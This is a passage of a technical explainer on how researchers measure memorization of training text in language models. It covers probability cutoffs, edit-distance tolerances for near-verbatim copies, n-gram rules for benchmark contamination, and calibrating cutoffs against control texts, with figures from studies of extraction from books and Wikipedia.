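Most of the 200 books were like *Sandman Slim*, with little extractable text beyond the copyright notice. When the researchers drew ten passages from each of 4,000 randomly chosen books, only about 0.6% of the passages passed the cutoff for Llama 3.1 70B. That average is accurate for the collection, but it hides exceptions such as *Harry Potter*, which had a much higher share of extractable text.

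Coverage is also a looser measure than the share of suffixes that pass, because each character lies in roughly 20 overlapping suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them reaches a probability of 0.1%.

The effect of raising the cutoff varies by book. For Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*, raising it a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, removes about a fifth of the coverage, and raising it another fivefold, to 50%, removes more.

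For *Sandman Slim*, a strict cutoff reverses the order of two models. At a cutoff of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B has slightly higher coverage than Pythia 12B. At 75%, the earlier version of the study reports 0.00% for Llama and 0.22% for Pythia. Differences this small may come from boilerplate, so they are a poor basis for saying which model memorized more of the novel.

The length of the prompt can matter more than the probability cutoff. With the suffix length and the 0.1% cutoff unchanged, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens of *Beloved* raised coverage for Llama 3.1 70B from 12.5% to nearly 80%. Longer prompts don't make just any text extractable, since coverage of a novel published in 2025, after the model's release, stayed at 0% however long the prompt was. A low result with short prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a book.

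### A cutoff of one in ten million

Some researchers use far lower cutoffs. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model still reproduces memorized text when other text comes before the prefix. This matters because many chatbots add retrieved documents to the prompt before answering. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 passages of web text. They computed the probability of a 32-token suffix given the prefix alone, the prefix preceded by a related document, and the prefix preceded by an unrelated document.

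They counted a suffix as extractable if the natural logarithm of its probability was above −16, which means a probability above e^−16, or about 1.1 in 10 million. A suffix's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the cutoff averages −0.5 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for each token.

They justify the value with an attacker's budget, as Hayes and colleagues had proposed. At the cutoff, an attacker would need about 6 million attempts for a 50% chance of success. They consider that many attempts realistic for an automated attack. The attempts would cost about $200 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. They also wanted a permissive cutoff because they expected context to matter most for weakly memorized passages, which a strict cutoff would have excluded.

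Most passages that were extractable without context remained so with either document, especially when the prefix was long. Adding a document pushed some passages below the cutoff and a smaller number above it. Most of these passages had been close to the cutoff without context, and passages far from it almost never crossed. A yes or no for a borderline passage therefore gives little information, because adding an unrelated document can reverse it. An evaluator can show how much this matters by reporting how many passages lie near the cutoff.

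Satvaty and colleagues repeated the analysis at cutoffs from −22 to −10. An even chance of success takes about 2.5 billion attempts at −22 and 15,000 at −10. The number of extractable passages changed, but the pattern stayed the same, with most remaining extractable in every context and smaller groups appearing or disappearing. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of −16. But they tested no cutoff as high as the book study's 0.1%, which is about −6.9 on the same scale, so their results don't show how context affects passages that someone could extract in a thousand attempts.

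The sweep also can't show that the passages above the cutoff are memorized. A model might average a probability of 0.61 per token on predictable web text, such as a cookie notice, without having memorized that particular copy. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on emails outside its training data, allowing 500,000 attempts and requiring a 90% chance of success. Their cutoff, about 1 in 200,000 for 50 tokens, is much stricter than −16 for 32 tokens, but 0.3% of the unseen emails still passed, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

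With 32-token prefixes, only about 0.6% of the web passages passed the −16 cutoff for Llama 3 8B in any of the three contexts. If 0.3% of unseen web text also passed, half of the passages that passed could be false positives. Predictable text would probably stay predictable whatever document came before it, so some passages that remained extractable in every context may never have been memorized.

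## Choosing how close counts as the same text

Exact matching is also a cutoff, with a tolerance of zero. If a model writes out a page of a novel but drops one comma, every passage that has that comma in the original counts as a failure. An evaluator who wants to accept small differences has to decide how to measure them and how many to allow. Anyone searching training data for a text has to make the same decision.

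### One sentence, four scores

Suppose a novel contains this invented sentence of 20 words: "The keeper climbed the iron stairs at dusk and counted each step aloud so nobody below would hear him crying." Here are three outputs that a model might produce:

- **Changed words:** "The keeper climbed the iron steps at dusk and counted each one aloud so nobody below could hear him crying."
- **Moved words:** "At dusk the keeper climbed the iron stairs and counted each step aloud so nobody below would hear him crying."
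- **Paraphrase:** "Every evening an old man went up a metal staircase, saying numbers loudly to hide his sobs from people downstairs."

Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The longest common run is the number of words in the longest unbroken sequence that appears in both texts. An overlap score is the share of the output's n-grams (short sequences of n words or tokens) that also occur in the original. Coverage, as before, is the share of the original that lies inside matching runs of some minimum length. Differences in capitalization and punctuation don't count in the table.

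| Output | Edit distance in words | Longest common run | Overlap of three-word sequences | Coverage by runs of five or more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed words | 3 | 5 words | 50% | 50% |
| Moved words | 4 | 12 words | 78% | 90% |
| Paraphrase | 20 | 0 words | 0% | 0% |

The output with changed words is closest to the original by edit distance, but the one with moved words is closest by the other three scores. Under a limit of three edits, only the output with changed words would count as the same text. Requiring at least ten matching words in a row would reverse that result. Neither output would count under a limit of one edit per ten words, although most readers would call either one a copy. The paraphrase scores as unrelated to the original on all four measures.

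Some studies use a simpler measure, the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where the two texts differ. It gives the output with moved words a distance of 8, because none of its first eight words line up with the original. Adding a single word at the start of a long passage can make nearly every later word count as different.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses coverage and the longest common run to infer whether a text was in a model's training data. The method gives the model the start of the text, samples several continuations and scores each one against the true continuation. It then combines the scores, for example by taking the highest, and classifies the text as training data if the result exceeds a cutoff. As with pooled matches, the right cutoff depends on the number of samples.

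### Five edits in 50 tokens

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) accepts an output if it is within five token edits of the true 50-token suffix. Many outputs can meet this condition, so the researchers add up their probabilities and count the passage as extracted if the total is at least 0.1%, the same minimum as in the study of 200 books.

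Nobody can compute this total directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change two tokens out of 50. A reliable estimate near the 0.1% cutoff would require sampling about 100,000 outputs per passage. The researchers instead adapted beam search, keeping the 20 most probable partial outputs at each step. The search ends with up to 800 complete outputs and their exact probabilities. Adding the probabilities of those within five edits gives a lower bound on the total. This takes about as much computation as sampling 20 outputs.

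The search finds most of the outputs that matter because a probable output can contain few tokens other than the most probable one at each step. Any such token has a probability of at most 50%, so ten of them would bring the output's probability below 0.1%. An output above the cutoff can therefore contain at most nine.

Llama 1 13B produces the exact text of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* in 14.3% of attempts. Greedy decoding gives a slightly different version. Versions within five edits of the passage have a combined probability of at least 71.6%, so a user would usually get the passage or something very close to it.

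The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The table shows the share that counted as extracted.

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing five edits raises the rate by about one percentage point with either method. On 5,000 passages written after the training data ends, the rates stay close to zero, so coincidence can't explain much of the increase.

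Llama 2 70B had 4,324 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*, of which 1,606 counted only because of the tolerance. In 1,289 of those, the exact text could not appear because at least one of its tokens was outside the 40 most probable. The differences were often trivial. In one passage, the model put a space after the dash in "money—that", and the near-verbatim versions had a combined probability of 77.7%. For the much smaller Llama 2 7B, 76 of 240 extractable passages depended on the tolerance. Exact matching therefore misses about a third of the extractable passages for both models, so it understates how much each has memorized but barely affects the comparison between them.

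#### Memorized passages that still fail

A limit of five edits is too strict for some passages. Cooper and colleagues read outputs that were probable enough to count but exceeded the limit, and most were clearly memorized text with different punctuation or formatting. A few matched another part of the same book, which this test can't detect because it compares each output with only one expected suffix.

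They also compared the five-edit limit with BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation that combines the shares of matching sequences of one to four words. An earlier study had chosen a BLEU cutoff of 0.75 after reading examples. For Llama 2 70B and *Winnie-the-Pooh*, exact matching found 624 passages, the five-edit limit found 895 and the BLEU cutoff found 1,012.

BLEU found 123 passages that the edit limit missed. Many were 6 to 15 edits from the original because of line breaks, punctuation styles or slight rearrangements. The edit limit found six that BLEU missed, including some with unusual capitals in made-up words, where one small change breaks several four-word sequences. The researchers read the passages on which the measures disagreed, and all were near-copies. Neither measure found a match in three chapters of a control text. Accepting any passage that passes either test therefore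 looks safe here and would give 1,018 passages.

Edit distance also gives every edit the same weight. Replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones can use up all the allowed edits without changing a word, while deleting "not" counts as one edit and reverses the meaning of a sentence. An evaluator can partly fix this by first removing differences that never matter for the text in question, such as quotation-mark styles, and then allowing only a few edits to the rest.

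### Long passages with small gaps

Small differences accumulate in long outputs, so a fixed number of edits doesn't suit them. *Extracting books from production language models* uses a score called near-verbatim recall, which it computes in these steps:

1. Find exact runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and in the output.
2. Join neighbouring runs if the gap between them is at most two words, and drop any resulting block with fewer than 20 matching words.
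3. Join the remaining blocks if the gap is at most ten words, and drop any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the length of the book.

Both rounds of joining also require the gaps in the two texts to be similar in length, which prevents the program from joining unrelated fragments. The earlier 200-word passage with every tenth word changed would pass this test, and 180 of its words would be counted.

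The score is deliberately conservative. It leaves out the words in the gaps, and it can miss passages that the model reproduces out of order. The first filter can also remove pieces that the second round would have joined. Suppose an output reproduces 2,000 words of a novel but changes two consecutive words in every 20. The program joins the 18-word runs into one block and counts 1,800 words. If the output changes three consecutive words in every 20, the gaps are too wide for the first round to join the 17-word runs, and the first filter removes them because they are too short. The score is zero, although 85% of the words match in order.

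For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the highest scores were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the scores can't be used to rank them. The longest block, from Gemini, had 9,070 matching words. A minimum of 50 or 200 words would have made little difference to a block of that size. Most of the other experiments gave scores of 10% or less, but a low score can represent a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

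The researchers tried to use a novel from July 2025 as a control, but no model got past its opening, so they had no long output to score. The 100-word minimum therefore rests on the argument that a match that long is unlikely to happen by chance, and this argument is weaker for a legal form or a recipe than for a novel.

### Copying without shared wording

GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, yet some of its output retold the opening scene with the same characters and events. *Extracting books from production language models* reports that this kind of reuse was frequent for every model and book, but doesn't measure it. CopyBench, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues created in 2024, measures both literal and non-literal copying, such as the reuse of a book's events and characters.

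Non-literal copying is weaker evidence than literal copying that a model has memorized a book's text. Reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction describe a novel's events, so a model could retell the story without having seen the novel. A control would have to be a book whose story people discuss widely online but whose text was not in the training data.

### When a text counts as training data

By definition, a model can only have memorized a text that was in its training data. Checking this can be difficult even with access to the data, which may contain the same text with another date, a different spelling or half of its sentences missing. Researchers commonly decide whether two versions count as the same text by comparing their n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens.

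Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, examined a simple version of this rule, under which a text counts as being in the training data if the two share at least one run of *n* tokens. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. When they gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly for 151,598 documents.

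They removed these 50-token sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. With *n* at 50, they removed only exact copies, and the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. With *n* at 5, they removed every stretch of text that shared any five tokens with a sequence, and the new model completed about 1%. By the 50-token rule, the new model had reproduced tens of thousands of texts that were not in its training data.

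The researchers' explanation is that the exact rule missed near-duplicates, which stayed in the training data. They took a random sample of the sequences that the model still completed, searched the original data for text within 20 edits, and found near-duplicates of every sequence in the sample. After the five-token filter, the completions were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had reproduced a text by doing anything more creative than continuing a pattern or piecing together similar texts. Their experiment therefore gives no reason to doubt that a long, distinctive match comes from the training data.

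They also showed how someone could exploit the rule. They took recent texts that were very unlikely to be in the models' training data and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, such as by replacing about half of the tokens at random or changing the case of letters. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts word for word, although the copies shared no long run of tokens with it. A dishonest developer could use the same method to train on test questions and still report that the training data didn't contain them.

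A much smaller *n* doesn't solve the problem. If *n* were five tokens, or about four words, nearly every text would count as training data, including texts written after the model's training ended.

### Searching the web for extracted passages

The matching rule also affects claims about where a model got a text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study behind the dispute over five-word matches, tested whether its models could have learned the books from excerpts on the web. It searched two collections of web text, with 3.71 trillion and 4.51 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest distinct runs it had extracted from each book.

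With exact matching, about 61% of the runs, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words, were absent from both collections. When the search ignored case and punctuation, only about 13% of these long runs were absent. The paper's opening summary gives only the exact-matching figures and presents them as strong circumstantial evidence that the models were trained on complete books. It also notes that 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books.

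The researchers also note that exact matching counts longer runs as absent more often. This would happen even if every run were on the web. Suppose each word has a 1% chance of differing between the run and its web copy because of a curly apostrophe or a missing hyphen. An exact search would then find a 20-word run 82% of the time (0.99^20), but a 150-word run only 22% of the time (0.99^150).

The 13% figure is the better evidence, but it could still be too high. Even when the search ignores case and punctuation, one spelling mistake, or "gray" for "grey", makes a 150-word run count as absent. The two collections also cover only part of the web. But finding a run on the web doesn't show that the model learned it there, since it may also have seen the whole book, so for most of the long runs the search can't settle which source the model learned from. The books also appear in pirated collections,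 which shows that developers could have used complete copies, regardless of how the search treats punctuation.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. If a model has seen the questions in training, a high score may reflect memory more than ability, a problem known as contamination. Developers therefore search their training data for benchmark questions, and they have used many different matching rules. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, review several from the years 2020 to 2023:

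| Model | When a question counts as contaminated |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | It shares a run of 8 to 13 words with the training data (the length depends on the benchmark) |
| PaLM | More than 70% of its eight-word sequences occur in the training data |
| GPT-4 | Any of three random 50-character strings from it occurs in the training data |
| Llama 2 | A large share of its tokens lies in matches of at least 10 tokens, with up to four mismatches allowed |

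These rules can disagree about the same question. Suppose a website copies a 40-word question but changes the 12th, 24th and 36th words. The copy shares no 13-word run with the original, so it passes GPT-3's rule at that length. Only 12 of its 33 eight-word sequences match, or 36%, so it passes PaLM's rule too. Whether GPT-4's rule catches it depends on which strings the program draws. Llama 2's rule labels the question "dirty" because more than 80% of it lies in matching runs. That rule labels a question "clean" if less than 20% matches. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) later applied the same two percentages to 50-character strings, with "suspicious" for anything in between.

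#### How much of the score is due to leaks

Singh and colleagues propose a method called ConTAM, which judges rules for matching text by their effect on benchmark scores. They use a rule to divide the benchmark into contaminated and clean questions. The estimated performance gain from contamination is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean questions.

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. A loose matching rule flags 200 questions, of which the model gets 90% right. It scores 65% on the other 800, so the estimated gain is five points. A strict rule flags only 20 of those 200, again with 90% correct. The model scores 69.6% on the other 980, so the same answers now give an estimated gain of 0.4 points.

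The researchers compared four kinds of rule on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Requiring matches longer than eight tokens, or ignoring text that appears only once in the training data, missed contamination that affected scores. The best rule overall used only the longest match in each question. Adding up all matches can make a question look contaminated when its phrases come from many unrelated pages. Larger models often gained more from the same contamination, and the best cutoff differed between models and benchmarks. The researchers conclude that many developers have underestimated how much contamination affects their scores, probably because their rules missed too much of it.

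But a larger estimated gain doesn't always mean a better rule. Easy and famous questions are probably more common on the web, and a model may answer them correctly without having memorized them. A rule that flags these questions will show a gain even if the leak made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison shows only a correlation. Measuring the effect directly would require training a model with and without the questions.

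Recent reports use more elaborate rules. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives more weight to rare n-grams, so stock phrases count for less than unusual ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) modifies a tool from the same institute, raising the minimum match for questions from five tokens to eight, and removes documents that score at least 0.85. It reports that contamination is rare in its data and that most of the removed matches are near-exact copies. But a rule this strict would find few other kinds of match, and the report says its method can't detect paraphrased or translated questions.

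#### The same problem in different words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples with the same content as a test question but different wording. They searched all of the data used in the later stages of Olmo 3's training and 1% of the earlier data. A program picked out the examples closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. On pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, the judging model mistook at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates for duplicates.

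They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. They then applied several published rules to the duplicates. The table shows the share of duplicates each rule would have removed.

| Rule | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13-word runs | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4, 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
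| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested rules combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Whether these duplicates are leaks is debatable. The researchers count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another programmer's function that does the same. This is a common exercise, and a student who had practised it would not be accused of cheating. All of MBPP is contaminated by this definition, but that may only be because its tasks are ordinary.

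The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, but it didn't rise on a related benchmark of detective stories. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the style of one test and had not become better at reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the detective stories, where guessing gives about 24%, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement.

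In another experiment, they mixed rewritten questions into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how common such duplicates are in practice. Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data, so this doesn't mean that its published MuSR score is too high by that much.

If training on some questions raises scores on all of them, the ConTAM calculation can't detect the effect. In the first MuSR experiment, even a perfect rule would flag only the half of the questions that the model had trained on. Scores on the other half rose just as much, so the calculation would show no effect from contamination, despite the 20-point increase. The researchers could measure the increase only because they had tested the model before fine-tuning.

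## Calibrating a cutoff on text the model never saw

Researchers chose cutoffs such as 50 tokens, a probability of 0.1% or five edits either by convention or because they judged coincidence unlikely beyond that point. An evaluator can also measure how often coincidence happens by running the same test on control text, comparable text that the model cannot have been trained on. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule for setting a calibrated cutoff, one with a known or bounded false-positive rate.

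### How the test works

The rule is a conformal test, a statistical method that compares a score with a set of reference scores using only their ranks. The evaluator takes these steps:

1. Choose the candidates, which are passages known or suspected to be in the training data.
2. Choose control passages in the same way, with the same kind of source, format and length, but from text the model cannot have seen.
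3. Fix the prompts, the sampling settings and the highest acceptable false-positive rate before looking at any scores.
4. Score the candidates and the controls alike, for example by generation probability.
5. Count how many controls score at least as high as each candidate, and claim memorization only if there are few enough.

With *N* controls, the count gives a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1)

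The evaluator claims memorization if *p* is at most the acceptable false-positive rate. Suppose there are 99 controls and the acceptable rate is 5%. If three controls score at least as high as the candidate, *p* is 4/100 and the evaluator claims memorization. If five do, *p* is 6/100 and the evaluator does not. The cutoff is therefore the fifth-highest control score, which a candidate has to exceed.

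This works because, if a candidate was not in the training data and the evaluator chose it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It will therefore land in the top five 5% of the time. Statisticians call the condition behind this argument exchangeability. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

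The 1 in the formula counts the candidate itself, so *p* cannot be lower than 1/(*N* + 1). A candidate that beats all 99 controls gets a *p* of 1%, however large its lead, because a passage the model never saw would also come first one time in 100. A target rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 controls. Because *p* moves in steps of 1/(*N* + 1), a target between two steps rounds down to the lower one. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use the same formula for whole documents and point out that, with 99 controls, a target of 2.5% amounts to 2%.

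### Why success on training text alone proves nothing

Cooper and colleagues told the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 later passages, which served as controls. Someone who tested only the training passages could have reported a 70% extraction rate. In the conformal test, about 2,100 controls score as high as any reproduced training passage, so *p* is about 0.71 and no passage counts as memorized.

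The first study of extraction from large language models noted that its definition failed for prompts that ask the model to repeat a given sentence, so it used only short prefixes as prompts. Banning only requests to repeat a sentence would not have worked, because a user could ask for the sentence in lower case instead. No ban is necessary when the cutoff is set using controls, which are texts the model never saw in training. Anything that helps a model reproduce text whether or not it saw that text in training, such as copying from the prompt, predictable wording or a prompt that leaks the wording, also raises the controls' scores and therefore the cutoff.

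Control texts have to resemble the texts being tested. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) devised the method of searching for a prompt that produces a chosen quotation. They checked it on two kinds of text from outside the training data, random strings of tokens and sentences from recent news articles, and found no false positives. But their main results concerned famous quotations and came from different models. A quotable remark from after the training period was more like those quotations, and the method produced a false positive on it.

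Such errors can end up in court. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, reports hearing from prospective plaintiffs who wanted to cite the study that counted five-word matches. That study had no controls of this kind when it first appeared.

### Wikipedia at a fixed false-positive rate

In the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B, the 5,000 candidates came from entries dated 2021 to 2023 and the 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024.

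Greedy decoding either reproduces a passage or doesn't, so it allows only one cutoff, and the controls determine its false-positive rate. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 91 controls, which gives a rate of 92/5,001 (1.84%). With 50-token suffixes, it reproduced one, which gives 2/5,001 (0.04%).

Generation probabilities allow many cutoffs, so the evaluator can choose the false-positive rate first. For a rate of 0.1% with 5,000 controls, the cutoff is the fifth-highest control score.

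| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability cutoff for a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that cutoff, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The two probability cutoffs differ by a factor of about 100,000. At this false-positive rate, a 10-token suffix with a probability of 90% is not evidence of memorization, but a 50-token suffix that the model would produce once in 100,000 attempts is. The study of 200 books used a minimum of 0.1%, which is about 110 times the 50-token cutoff here. That study used other models and other text, but the comparison supports its authors' view that a lower minimum would have been safe.

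The last row of the table is a lower bound on the share of training passages the model has memorized, if the passages it hasn't memorized score like the controls. The true share can be higher because some memorized passages will fall below the cutoff.

#### How the chosen rate changes the result

An evaluator who calibrates must pick a false-positive rate instead of a probability. Cooper and colleagues repeated the 50-token test on three sizes of OLMo 2, sampling from all tokens instead of the 40 most probable. The table shows the estimated share of passages memorized at three target false-positive rates.

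| Target false-positive rate | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

The two larger models are indistinguishable at a target of 0.1%, but at 10% the largest is 3.4 percentage points ahead, well outside the margin of error.

Each row's figure is a lower bound, so the rows don't contradict each other. A loose rate such as 10% is better for estimating how much the models have memorized in total, but it is a poor basis for a claim about any single passage. At that rate, about 33% of the training passages clear the 32B model's cutoff, and as many as 10 of those 33 percentage points could be false positives. A strict rate is better for accusing someone of using a particular text, because at 0.1% only about one in 50 of the passages that clear the cutoff could be false positives.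 The loose rate also depends more on good matching, since controls that are slightly harder to predict than the candidates could produce a difference of several points by themselves.

#### What the rate guarantees

The certified rate is an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn, so a particular set can give a cutoff that is somewhat too high or too low. With 5,000 independently drawn controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate is between 0.03% and 0.21% for 95% of possible sets, and it exceeds the certified rate for 44% of all possible sets.

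With fewer controls, the spread is wider. If there are 99 controls and the target is 1%, the cutoff is the highest control score. The true rate exceeds 3% if all 99 controls fall below the top 3% of scores, which has a probability of 0.97^99, or about 5%. Collecting more controls, or aiming for a stricter rate than the one needed, makes it more likely that a particular cutoff meets the needed rate.

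### Controls that quote older text

A text published after the training period can still contain older text. Cooper and colleagues checked their 5,000 Wikipedia controls and found older text in 12 of them. Ten of these were among the highest-scoring controls. At the strictest rate that 5,000 controls allow, 1/5,001, the cutoff is the highest control score, so one such passage can distort it. Removing the 12 raised the estimated share of memorized passages at that rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

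Contaminated controls can hide memorization, but they don't lead to false claims of it, because they can only raise the cutoff. Cleaning the controls can lead to false claims, since each removal can lower the cutoff. Predictable phrases occur all over the web, so an evaluator who looks for reasons to drop high-scoring controls will find some. For suffixes of one or two tokens, nearly every control would count as contaminated. The evaluator can limit the risk of false claims by deciding beforehand how long a quotation has to be to disqualify a control, and by having someone check the controls without seeing their scores.

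### Four books and their authors' later books

An evaluator measuring how much of one book a model has memorized needs a different comparison, because there is no population of passages to sample from. Cooper and colleagues took four books from Llama 3.1's training data and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training data ends. They computed the generation probability of every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books. They set the cutoff at the highest probability in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

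The researchers first removed quotations of older text from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also contains lines from *The Hunger Games*. A single famous quotation could have pushed the cutoff close to 1. The researchers used the AI model Claude to trace the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person verified each one before they removed it.

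These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book in the training data | Later book | Cutoff | Coverage at the cutoff | Coverage at a cutoff 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
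| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | almost none | almost none |

The cutoffs are very low because they apply to the probability of 50 tokens together. A probability of 10^−21 corresponds to an average of 0.38 per token, and 10^−27 to 0.29. Apart from quotations, no 50-token suffix in *The Secret of Secrets* averaged more than 0.38 per token, whereas suffixes above that average covered more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*.

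#### One book's maximum is not a certified rate

The control book has no false positives only because the researchers set the cutoff at its highest score. Another new book might well contain a passage that scores higher. Neighbouring suffixes share most of their text, so the thousands of suffixes in one book are not independent controls. The highest score also varies a lot from book to book. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the four cutoffs range from 10^−36 to 10^−22.

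Raising the cutoff by a factor of 100,000 means requiring a 26% higher average probability per token. As the last column of the table shows, this lowers the coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* by 13 percentage points and that of the other two memorized books by 7 and 3. The exact percentages depend on the cutoff, but the model has clearly memorized large parts of all three books.

An evaluator who wants a certified rate for a whole book has to treat the book as one unit, so a rate of 1% requires 99 control books. Niu and colleagues do this for documents in general by splitting a document into chunks and giving each chunk a p-value based on a comparison with chunks from documents outside the training data. They then convert each p-value into cot(π*p*), which is zero when *p* is 0.5 and about 318 when it is 0.001, and average the results. A few memorized passages can therefore raise a long document's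 score substantially, whereas a plain average of the p-values would hide them. Finally, they rank the document's score among those of the control documents.

### Memorized but out of reach

A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At 1,000 attempts per second, this is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a passage can be memorized, but it makes little sense to call it extractable. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a definition in two parts. A passage is extractably memorized if

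- its score clears the cutoff set by matched controls, and
- a fixed procedure can generate it within a stated number of attempts with at least a stated probability, either by sampling or by another method of similar cost.

By the formula for *n* attempts, a 95% chance of success within 100,000 attempts requires a probability of about 0.003% per attempt. At that cutoff, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is in passages that can be extracted word for word, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. More than half of the book lies between the two cutoffs, where there is good evidence that the model has memorized the text, but 100,000 attempts would not give a 95% chance of obtaining it.

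The limit of 100,000 attempts is only an illustration, and an evaluator should replace it with the number of attempts a realistic user or attacker could make. The result also depends on the extraction method. Beam search, using about as much compute as 20 samples, recovered 17.1% of the book to within five edits. Passages covering 2.3% of the book would each have taken more than 100,000 samples to extract, so a limit on attempts alone would have missed them.

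Neither part of the definition settles how much reproduced text matters legally. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) agree that ruling out coincidence is the right standard for showing memorization, but argue that a model probably doesn't contain a "copy" in the legal sense if producing the text may take thousands of attempts.

### Whether old and new texts are comparable

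The certified rate holds only if the candidates, had they been left out of the training data, would have scored like the controls. Nobody outside the team appears to have replicated the experiments or published a reply, though the main objection to such comparisons predates the paper. Niu and colleagues prove the same guarantee for their own document scores, which supports the mathematics but not the results for books.

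Cooper and colleagues describe their test as a form of membership inference, which means testing whether a text was in a model's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish the false-positive rate of such a test for a commercial model. Newer texts mention events and names that were not in the training data, so the model would predict them less well than older texts even if it had memorized neither. When newer texts serve as controls, their scores are therefore too low, and so is the cutoff. Choosing texts from just before and just after the end of the training period reduces the problem, but this only allows tests of recent texts, and the dates developers give are not always accurate.

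Other people's writing about a famous text can also raise the probability a model assigns to it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have written about Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data, the model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it had been trained on reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan fiction about Harry Potter. When Llama 3.1's training data ended, 20 years of such material had accumulated about *The Da Vinci Code* and none about *The Secret of Secrets*.

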